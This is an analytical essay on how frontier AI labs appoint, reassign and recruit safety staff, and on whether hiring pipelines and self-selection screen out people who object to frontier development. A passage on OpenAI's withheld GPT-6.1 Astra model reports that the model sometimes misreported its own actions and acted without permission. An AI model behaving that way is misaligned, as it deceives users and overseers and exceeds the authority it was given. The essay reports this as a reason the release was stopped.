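# Who hires AI safety staff, and whether the hiring filters out dissent

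## Who appoints safety staff at AI companies

A handful of companies do frontier development, which means building AI systems at or beyond the most capable level that exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these labs, and Meta and xAI compete with them. Each lab employs safety staff to find, measure or reduce the dangers of its own models. Some of them test a new model before release, for instance to see whether it would help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Others design safeguards, and a few senior ones advise the company's leaders on whether to release a model. The labs hire these people themselves, much as they hire engineers and salespeople.

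Suppose a manager wants to ship a model next month, and the person who may advise against it was hired by that manager or by a colleague with the same deadline. Whoever did the hiring could have chosen someone who would seldom object, perhaps unintentionally, by favoring candidates who seemed "pragmatic". They could also have chosen the most stubborn tester in the field, reasoning that a disastrous release is worse than a late one. How often each happens, and whether another way of hiring would change the advice, depend first on who holds which powers over the job.

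### Five powers over a post

Different people can hold the powers involved in filling a safety post and removing someone from it. Nominating means putting names forward. Choosing means picking the person who gets the post, and only this power is appointment authority in the strict sense. Approving means accepting or refusing someone else's choice. Reassigning means moving the holder to another job at the same company, and dismissing means ending their employment. A US president nominates federal judges and the Senate approves them, but the president cannot later reassign or dismiss a judge over unwelcome rulings. In a company, the chief executive often holds all five powers or delegates them to managers who report to the chief executive.

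Reassignment draws the least attention of these. A dismissal makes news and may end in court, whereas a reassigned adviser keeps a salary and perhaps gains a grander title, and the company can truthfully say that nobody left, even though the adviser's post is now empty. Even an adviser whom outsiders had chosen carefully would have reason to be cautious with a boss who had that power.

Complaints about lab hiring often conflate two kinds of disagreement. An objector believes that the lab's frontier development is not justified, while a dissenter tells decision-makers that a particular plan should not go ahead. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs a safety committee at OpenAI, is a dissenter. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, he testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his committee had twice formally asked for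 a delay to a model. That testimony does not show that he is an objector, and he sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. An engineer who privately thinks nobody should build frontier AI systems but approves every release without comment is an objector but not a dissenter. Losing objectors weakens release decisions only if they would have dissented more often, or on better grounds, than the people who took the jobs.

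### OpenAI's heads of preparedness

OpenAI's use of these powers is well documented because its safety leaders have changed often and reporters have covered the changes. In 2023 the company set up a Preparedness team to track and forecast catastrophic risks from its models, and put Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, in charge. In July 2024 it removed him and gave him a job on AI reasoning, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still work on core AI safety. Less than a week later, Democratic senators wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, with questions about safety at the company.

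OpenAI did not publicly announce Madry's move, according to Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, while Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, ran its daily operations.

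Candela was head of preparedness for about eight months. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications of AI, and he presented the change as a return to hands-on work after years in management. OpenAI again said nothing publicly at the time. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he later moved to lead recruiting at OpenAI. Preparedness had no dedicated permanent head for about ten months.

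By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the post at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. On 4 February 2026 Altman announced on X that Dylan Scandinaro, a hire from Anthropic, would fill it (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role", according to the fuller text in Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The wording suggests that Altman met candidates and made the choice himself. He mentioned no approval by the board or a committee in the passages Mint quoted, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone else could have refused the appointment.

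Scandinaro wrote on the same day of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Altman had picked someone who describes the danger in strong terms, which counts against the crudest version of the worry, that chief executives fill these posts with people who see no danger. But this does not make Scandinaro an objector, as he had spent more than three years at Google DeepMind and Anthropic before joining a third lab.

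The moves of 2024 and 2025 show that OpenAI's management could empty the company's main catastrophic-risk post without an announcement and leave it without a permanent holder for most of a year. Critics sometimes infer more than this, but neither NBC Los Angeles nor Obsolete reported that Madry or Candela had opposed a release, and Candela said he had wanted to move. The senators' letter came after Madry's removal, so the letter cannot have prompted his removal unless OpenAI saw it coming.

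### The Safety Advisory Group and its rotating chair

OpenAI's head of preparedness gives advice but does not make the final decision. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its rules for models that could cause severe harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that, under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's management, which then decides.

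An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated all safety governance under this group and that its leadership rotated every year to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. Under the one-year rotation, her term would have ended around February 2026. The spokesperson credited her with "all of the evaluation calls" about which mitigations were necessary, although the group formally only makes recommendations. The framework did not identify the group's members.

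A fixed term can protect an adviser if nobody may end it early, because the chair can then give unwelcome advice for a year without being removed for it. But the spokesperson mentioned no such protection, and a short term also lets whoever fills the seat replace a chair who gives unwelcome advice without having to explain a removal. Rotation helps dissent only when someone other than the release manager controls both the next appointment and any removal.

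### The reorganisation of July 2026

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, according to a Wired report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese's role expanded from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and become head of safety systems in 2024, told staff that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reports to Glaese. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

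Chen defended the change by saying that safety work had become harder to coordinate now that OpenAI trains models much faster and releases them more often. He wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. His argument has some merit, since testers who see a model early can still change how engineers train it, whereas in the final week they can do little except approve or reject it. But the head of safety systems now has a boss who also answers for research progress. If the two duties conflict, the same person weighs them and judges the performance of the subordinate who raised the concern.

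It is unclear whether Jain is still the interim head. According to Stan, OpenAI was looking for a permanent head in July. By late September, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) and *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026) both called Jain "head of safety systems", without "interim". Reporters often shorten titles, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI made the appointment permanent, and no announcement of a permanent appointment or a successor has surfaced.

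Both articles cover OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Jain told the BBC that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission. So within three months of the reorganisation, a safety head who reports to the research side was publicly defending a decision not to release a model. This is one case, and neither article covers who first argued for withholding the model or whether anyone senior resisted.

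David Robinson's departure, which became public in October 2026, made it even less clear who held which title. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* described him as leader of the Safety Systems team since 2024, the year Heidecke became head of safety systems. Robinson worked on safety transparency, including the system cards OpenAI publishes about its models, and Mint listed Heidecke separately among the year's departures. The two men seem to have held different posts, and Robinson's exit does not indicate that OpenAI has replaced Jain. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reported that OpenAI's leadership also dismissed three researchers that autumn, accusing them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation.

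### What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may decide

Kolter's Safety and Security Committee is outside this chain of command. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI Group builds and sells the models, and is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This structure dates from a restructuring in October 2025, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets the committee's place in it.

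Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

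The memorandum covers personnel in much less detail. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. No clause lets the committee nominate, choose or approve a head of preparedness or a head of safety systems, and none lets it block a reassignment or dismissal. Replacing the head of safety systems might itself count as an action "relating to safety and security", which would bring it under the approval right. Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has published neither its reading of that phrase nor the September 2024 written consent that defines the committee's authority, as Not For Private Gain pointed out.

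The committee has used its power over model releases. It has made two formal requests for delay, and Kolter, its chair, testified that its requests for more data had held up other models and that the company had not pushed back. Kolter's account is not independent, and the public does not know when or why the committee made the two formal requests. Still, the committee has apparently slowed releases without any power over staff appointments, so dissent can enter the process by means other than control over hiring.

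It depends on other people for its facts. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum requires the company to lend employees to the nonprofit free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them, but the company's managers hire those employees and can move them.

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, Madry and other senior staff. Altman had left by that September, when OpenAI announced Kolter as chair. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. The foundation included a readiness to disagree among its stated reasons for the appointment, writing that its governance is stronger with "people prepared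 to challenge prevailing assumptions". It named no outside nominator. The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, and until Christiano arrived, every board member except Kolter was also one of those directors.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, includes the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, the officer approves training and deployment decisions together with the chief executive, receives reports of non-compliance, and proposes policy changes to the board. Sharing those decisions gives the officer more formal power than OpenAI's head of preparedness has. Anthropic announced that month that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, had succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in the post, but it did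 not say who had chosen him. A co-founder is hard to sideline, which favours independence, but Kaplan also has as large a stake in the company's success as almost anyone there.

People often cite Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the outside check on these appointments. Anthropic described it in 2023 as a group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. That share of the board was meant to grow to a majority. The trustees do not hire staff. They can influence a safety appointment only through the directors they elect, who supervise the chief executive, who in turn oversees whichever manager does the hiring.

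The other three labs have published less about these roles. Their February 2025 frameworks describe the duties of insiders but don't explain who picks them. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. Meta's Frontier AI Framework leaves the decision to senior people at the company, and xAI's draft framework included a plan to designate internal "risk owners".

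### Independent oversight in the published frameworks

Where the frameworks bring in outsiders, it is to examine models or procedures. Anthropic's October 2024 policy committed the company to commissioning a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards. In both cases the company selects the reviewer. Altman has since said that OpenAI is ready to admit independent evaluators, according to Kommersant.

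OpenAI's commitments also vary between its documents. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to match legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and found the newer text weaker, noting that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders and that the Safety Advisory Group is no longer assigned responsibility for judging whether safeguards suffice. The difference matters because breaking the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law. Not For Private Gain is a committed critic of OpenAI, but it cites section numbers that anyone can check. OpenAI (2026) had already written that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

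OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the text does not reflect the committee's power to halt a release as the attorneys general negotiated it. In August 2026 the company committed to updating the framework, but its *Safety* news page has no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

| Role | Who appoints | Who can reassign or remove |
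|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Chief executive announced the choice in 2026; any approval by others undisclosed | Management, which moved the holder in 2024 |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Undisclosed; interim head since July 2026, permanent status unclear | Undisclosed; the post reports to the vice-president of research and safety |
| OpenAI, chair of the Safety Advisory Group | One-year rotation; the spokesperson did not say who picks | Not stated by the spokesperson |
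| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation, from its own board | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI Group PBC, directors | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated in the October 2024 announcement | Not stated in the October 2024 announcement |
| Anthropic, part of the board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
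| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, internal reviewers | Not stated in the February 2025 frameworks | Not stated in the February 2025 frameworks |

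## How people reach safety jobs at the labs

Even a manager with full authority over hiring has to choose from the people who apply. Many applicants for research jobs on the labs' safety teams come through a small set of programmes. A typical candidate takes an introductory course on AI risk, joins a mentored fellowship, writes a paper with a mentor who may work at a lab, and then applies for a job with that mentor as a referee.

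Other people skip the fellowships. In late 2025 MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the larger fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It found that labs separate research on new safety ideas from building safeguards into products, which is engineering work, and fill the engineering jobs largely from their own staff. The fellowships therefore lead mainly to research jobs.

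### Courses and job listings

Almost anyone can start preparing for a safety job. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit, runs introductory courses, while ARENA and ML4Good run technical boot camps. One MATS employee spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, then changed careers in 2025 after taking courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. People who prefer to do independent research can apply for grants, and MATS points them to several funders, including Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that called itself Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving also supports other steps toward a safety job. It funds MATS, and in 2023 it was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

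80,000 Hours chooses which vacancies to list on its job board, though it does not hire for the labs. The board lists 39 open safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In July 2026 the board's manager stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager explained in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that AI could transform the world within five years, and that experienced people would do more good working on that. Roughly 88% of the board's users over the previous year had clicked only or mostly on AI-related jobs.

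These readers worry about AI, but they don't necessarily approve of the labs. The head of the job board has written that a listing is not an endorsement, and that some listed employers have missions the head disagrees with. After critical news stories about OpenAI, 80,000 Hours cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. In its 2023 career review, it told readers to avoid certain lab jobs, such as marketing, fundraising and making the training of large models more efficient, unless they "feel awesome about the lab being a force for good". A reader who doubted a lab could follow this advice and still apply to its safety team.

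80,000 Hours also runs searches for employers, and about half the people those employers eventually hired had never been in its database. It is now recruiting someone to improve the database, partly through partnerships with fellowships.

### Getting into MATS

MATS places newcomers with established researchers for ten to twelve weeks, and about three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension. For summer 2026, it offered places to 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%). These figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data that is not hosted on its own website. The acceptance rate is within the 4–7% range given on MATS's official advice page.

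A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Further automated scoring, mostly of research and technical skill, cut the pool to 804 people, who could then apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and the top-ranked applicants got offers.

MATS mentors make the final choice of fellows, and some of them work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In effect, lab employees help choose the people who will later apply to their employers. MATS chooses the mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. It planned to choose among the mentors with advice from people with a range of perspectives within the field of existential AI safety. Someone who rejects the field's premises would fall outside that range.

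MATS has trained more than 500 people. In its recruiting post for summer 2026, it said about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, but it has since given that figure only for alumni who graduated before 2025, which leaves out the most recent cohorts. MATS has an interest in a high number because it uses the number to attract applicants and depends on donors who want people to enter the field. Neither statement includes the share working at each lab, or even the share at labs as opposed to nonprofits and government. A job at a lab also isn't necessarily a safety job. In a 2024 survey, some MATS alumni said they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general ability.

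### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic runs a fellowship that leads more directly to a job. It began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and now takes several cohorts a year. Fellows work with Anthropic researchers, mostly on models and tools available outside the company. Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers.

In its advert for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of previous fellows had received full-time offers. A newer advert gives 25–50%, and Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported the same range. The company may have changed the wording because the rate varies by cohort. A high rate helps it recruit. Outsiders cannot work out how many safety staff the programme supplies, because they don't have the size of each cohort or the number of fellows who accepted offers.

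Even at 25%, the fellowship works as a long job interview, because Anthropic can watch someone work for four months before deciding whether to hire them. A sceptic has time to win people over, but supervisors also have plenty of time to notice opinions they dislike.

OpenAI announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April 2026, running from September to the following February. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* noted that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker report that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI asks fellows for a substantial piece of research by the end and gives them no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). It did not mention full-time offers in the announcement, and the first fellows have not yet finished.

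| Fellowship | Length | Support for each fellow | Who pays | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel | Philanthropic donors | Mentors, after central screening (summer 2026 process) |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Anthropic | Constellation manages applications and interviews; final decision-maker not named |
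| OpenAI, 2026–27 pilot | Just under 5 months | Stipend of unstated size, plus computing support | OpenAI | OpenAI reviews applications |

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, is involved in both lab programmes. Besides its work for Anthropic, it provides desks for OpenAI's fellows and the contact address for their applications. It also runs its own five-month fellowship, which it describes in *Astra Fellowship*. A candidate who makes a poor impression at Constellation could find it harder to get into several programmes, although neither lab has disclosed how much say Constellation has over who gets in.

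### References and fit with the mission

The managers whom MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. If they lacked it, they wanted a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Senior researchers can supervise only a few juniors, so the managers were wary of using that limited supervision on a bad hire.

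MATS's own applicants show a similar pattern. Mentors ranked 19.6% of those with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Applicants with such referees probably had more relevant experience too, so the reference itself may explain only part of the gap. The analysis recommends showing reviewers more prominently whether an applicant has such a referee, as an easy way to answer "is this person in the field?" A capable critic who has never worked with anyone in the field starts at a disadvantage, even if nobody asks about their beliefs.

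Staff are mission-aligned, in the sense that matters for internal dissent, if they share a lab's stated purpose, including the belief that it is justified in building frontier AI. Recruiters often use the phrase more loosely. MATS wants "clear mission alignment", but its mission is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and many people who object to labs building frontier AI would say they object for that reason. Anthropic's advert similarly describes a good candidate as someone motivated by reducing catastrophic risks. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a September notice for the January 2027 cohort, says applicants need strong Python skills and "an interest in Anthropic’s mission".

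Anthropic also says in its advert that it looks for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", which is more likely to put objectors off. Someone who could pass every technical test but thinks the company should not be building its models might decide not to apply. OpenAI set no comparable condition in its announcement. It put research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of specific credentials, and required references.

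Neither company's advert lists what interviewers ask about a candidate's values. Anthropic describes its process for fellows as an application and references check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion, with no separate interview on values or culture. Candidates for permanent jobs may face other questions. Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that many operations jobs in AI safety don't need deep mission alignment, whereas leadership and independent roles "greatly benefit" from it. He was writing about the field's organisations generally, but if labs follow the same reasoning, they will look hardest at candidates' beliefs when filling the senior posts that advise on releases.

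Anthropic writes that it strives for "a range of diverse perspectives on our team". The sentence ends a paragraph encouraging people from underrepresented groups to apply, and it does not mention disagreement over whether to train or release a model. The OpenAI Foundation more explicitly welcomed Christiano's readiness to disagree, but he was joining a board.

### Moves between labs, evaluators and government

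People already in the field also move between labs. Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a research team on model policy and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team (The Decoder, *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). Her new manager, Jan Leike, had made the same move after leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly accusing it of putting new products ahead of safety.

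Scandinaro went the other way in 2026, and Christiano worked for the US government between leaving OpenAI and joining its foundation's board. Outside evaluators recruit from the same pool. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow and a MATS mentor, runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

Leike's case suggests that someone who loudly criticises one lab can still be hired by another, and that a rival may even count the criticism in their favour. It is weak evidence about people who think no lab should be doing this work, since he joined another lab.

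### What the recruiting pool has in common

Sociologists and other researchers have studied the AI safety community as a culture with its own way of deciding what is true. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the long-term future and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and only later realises how much one community has shaped those decisions.

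*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses that study to warn about monoculture, noting that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Hiring through trusted referees fits this description well. But Ahmed and colleagues described how ideas and people circulate, and did not measure whether employers reject people who disagree.

The community is also less uniform than it looks from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of the community's experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, and found them split on many important questions. When asked about the movement's mistakes, some named its insularity and its support for the leading AI companies, while others named its advocacy of a pause in development. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which would exaggerate the split. But everyone in the sample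 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older organisation that many of the interviewees criticised.

Views seem to differ between labs and universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that AI progress could become explosive. Labs might attract or pick people who already believe this, but people might also come to believe it after they arrive, because of what they see there or because their colleagues do. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours relayed a similar warning that a lab employee may come to care less about safety without ever hearing a good argument for doing so.

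### Separating belief from skill

The most direct evidence of belief screening, meaning selection by whether applicants share the selector's views, comes from the MATS data. Applicants for summer 2026 had to put AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors went on to rank 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% in the highest. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher score about 65% of the time. The analysis calls the question "a cheap and effective screen" and recommends keeping it.

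That fourfold gap is suggestive, but skill may explain much of it. People who have studied AI safety seriously are more likely both to know which risks the field puts first and to have the research experience that mentors want. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* checked this among 791 applicants who reached the final stage of the main research track. Adding the risk score to the skills score only slightly improved predictions of who would be ranked, and the margin of error included no improvement. But most low scorers had already left the pool by then, so the check could miss earlier screening.

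Mentors' later ratings don't settle the matter either. Mentors grade fellows on mission alignment as well as domain skill, research execution and knowledge of AI safety, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* But the four grades are so closely correlated that MATS (2026) treats them as essentially one measure of overall quality. A mentor impressed by a fellow's research apparently tends to rate their mission alignment higher too.

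More importantly, the question did not measure whether applicants object to frontier development. An objector could match the reference ordering perfectly and conclude from it that the labs should stop. To find out whether the route filters out objectors, a programme would have to ask every applicant whether frontier development is justified, hide the answers from the selectors, and compare offer rates among equally skilled applicants. If objectors received offers less often, the selectors must have been responding to something that goes with the belief, such as who the referees were or how candidates described their motives. The programme could find out which by removing those details from a random half of the applications.

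Even that would miss people who never applied, so researchers would also have to survey students on the introductory courses and follow them for several years. They would also have to ask new hires the same question on their first day and again a year later, to distinguish the views people brought to a lab from those they picked up there.

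## The view that self-selection removes objectors

Self-selection is the sorting that happens when people decide for themselves whether to apply for a job, accept it and stay. A lab does not have to reject people who think frontier development is wrong if they never apply, and it does not learn about qualified researchers who read a job advert and decide they could not work there. Self-selection could shape a safety team more than anything the interviewers ask.

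### Attraction, selection and attrition

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the idea its best-known form in his 1987 article "The People Make the Place". He restated it in *People Management in Work Organizations* (2020), writing that an organisation is what it is because of the people it attracts and selects, and those who stay. In his example, accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into the two occupations.

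The attraction-selection-attrition model describes a repeating cycle that makes an organisation's staff more alike. People tend to like those who resemble them, so they apply where they expect to fit. Existing staff choose among the applicants partly on the same basis, and recruits who turn out not to fit are more likely to leave. Those who remain then attract and choose the next recruits. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, notes that Schneider and his colleagues expected this to harm organisations by making them ingrown and resistant to change.

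Schneider still tells companies to hire for fit. He recommends tests, work simulations and structured interviews to find people who suit the job, the company's ways of working and its leaders' strategic goals. He can hold both positions because people who fit tend to perform better, which a company notices quickly, whereas the harm from having similar staff may not show until circumstances change. But his advice is awkward to apply to safety staff, because if the leaders' goal is to release a more capable model this year, the candidate who best fits that goal wants the release to happen.

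At a lab, attraction might filter out an objector who decides not to apply after reading that Anthropic wants fellows interested in working there full-time. Selection might filter out one who has no referee the hiring manager trusts. Attrition would filter out one who got in, argued against a few launches, lost each time and left.

The evidence for the first stage is mixed even in ordinary companies. Billsberry found that 621 applicants to nine British utilities chose jobs by type of work rather than by company. But few people think it is wrong to supply water or electricity, so utilities are a poor place to look for moral objections to an employer.

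People can also change their minds instead of leaving. Billsberry describes an older study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative backgrounds adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. If the same happened at a lab, the number of objectors would fall even if nobody resigned.

### An invented example with 1,000 candidates

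The three stages compound quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for safety jobs at a lab, and 600 of them are objectors. Suppose also that 10% of the objectors and 50% of the others apply. The lab makes offers to 10% of the objectors who apply and 20% of the other applicants, and everyone who gets an offer accepts. Of those hired, half the objectors and 80% of the others stay.

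| Stage | Objectors | Others | Objectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Apply | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Join | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| Remain | 3 | 32 | 9% |

The arithmetic is simpler in odds, meaning the number of objectors for each non-objector. The odds start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. Each stage multiplies them by the objectors' rate divided by the others' rate, which gives 0.2 for applying (10% over 50%), 0.5 for offers and 0.625 for staying:

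1.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.094

That is the same as 3 to 32. Together the stages cut the odds by a factor of 16, and the decision to apply accounts for a factor of five. A lab that audited its hiring records would find that objectors made up 23% of applicants and 13% of recruits, but it would miss the much larger drop before anyone applied. Its managers might also see that 9% of their team object and conclude that few competent people do.

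Nobody has measured the real rates, and the starting figure of 60% may be far too high. If only 100 of the 1,000 were objectors, they would make up less than 1% of the staff remaining after the same filters. Changing who does the hiring would directly change only the hiring figure of 0.5, though it might also affect who applies and who stays.

### Why managers hire people who agree with them

The economist Eric Van den Steen has an explanation for the different offer rates in the example that doesn't assume the manager dislikes argument. A manager who sincerely believes that a certain safeguard is adequate will expect a candidate who shares that belief to make the right decision unsupervised, and one who disagrees to often be wrong. The manager therefore picks the candidate who agrees, in good faith. Candidates reason in much the same way, preferring a company whose decisions they expect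 to be sound.

In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010), Van den Steen shows how this screening and self-sorting, along with what employees learn together under a manager's direction, can produce a common outlook, often unintentionally. In his model, the outlook persists even as employees come and go. It is stronger among more important employees, and in firms where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions.

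For labs, which jobs objectors hold matters more than their average share of staff. Lab leaders hold strong views about AI, and a head of preparedness has far more influence over a launch than a junior tester. So a lab could employ several objectors in junior jobs and have none among the people who advise on releases.

Van den Steen worked out the consequences of shared beliefs in *Culture Clash*, a paper about mergers. Managers delegate more and monitor less. Employees work harder to carry out decisions, coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time trying to influence one another. But they experiment less and collect less information.

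The last two results are the worrying ones for safety work. If two colleagues disagree about whether a safeguard will hold, both have a reason to test it, since each expects the result to persuade the other. If they agree that it will hold, the test looks like a waste of a week. A product team might reasonably skip it, but safety staff are there to collect that kind of information.

These results come from a theoretical model of firms in general, so they can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be at OpenAI or Anthropic. Labs can also require tests whatever the staff expect to find, so the loss would fall mainly on optional work, such as following up an odd result that only someone with doubts would think worth pursuing. The extra communication could also help, because a tester who trusts a manager may report a problem sooner.

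### Opponents who apply because they are opponents

The example has so far treated all objectors alike, but *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) gives a reason to distinguish between them. It considers officials such as police officers and social workers, whose pay barely depends on how well they do the job but who often care a great deal about the people they deal with. In Prendergast's model, self-selection can fill an office with both the people the employer most wants and the people it least wants.

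The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* sets out the mechanism. An official decides clients' cases and gets more of them right by working hard. Someone thinking of applying compares taking the job with leaving it to another person, and cares about the clients either way. Let *v* stand for how much the applicant cares, with a negative value for hostility. Hard work gives accuracy *H*, coasting gives *L*, and the average official who might otherwise get the job achieves *A*, which lies between them. A supervisor checks a case with probability *r* and corrects any mistake. The official earns the wage *w* only if a check finds the decision correct. Hard work costs the official *d*, and a client who deserves a benefit gains *b* from receiving it. The applicant's gain from taking the job is then:

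- if they work hard: *Hrw* − *d* + ½*v*(*H* − *A*)(1 − *r*)*b*
- if they coast: *Lrw* + ½*v*(*L* − *A*)(1 − *r*)*b*

Because *H* is above *A*, the first gain grows as the applicant cares more about clients. Devoted people apply because they would do the job better than whoever else might get it. But *L* is below *A*, so the second gain grows as *v* falls. A hostile applicant likes the idea of giving clients worse service than the likely alternative would, and an indifferent one applies for the money. People in between stay away because they care too much to be comfortable doing little work and too little to work hard. A high enough wage would bring them in as well.

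Prendergast expects this split in jobs that people feel strongly about and that give them real discretion, such as immigration work, but not in jobs such as issuing driving licences. Advising on the release of a frontier model seems to meet both conditions. A lab might therefore attract enthusiasts and a few determined opponents who want to slow a launch or record what goes on inside, while people with moderate doubts look for other jobs.

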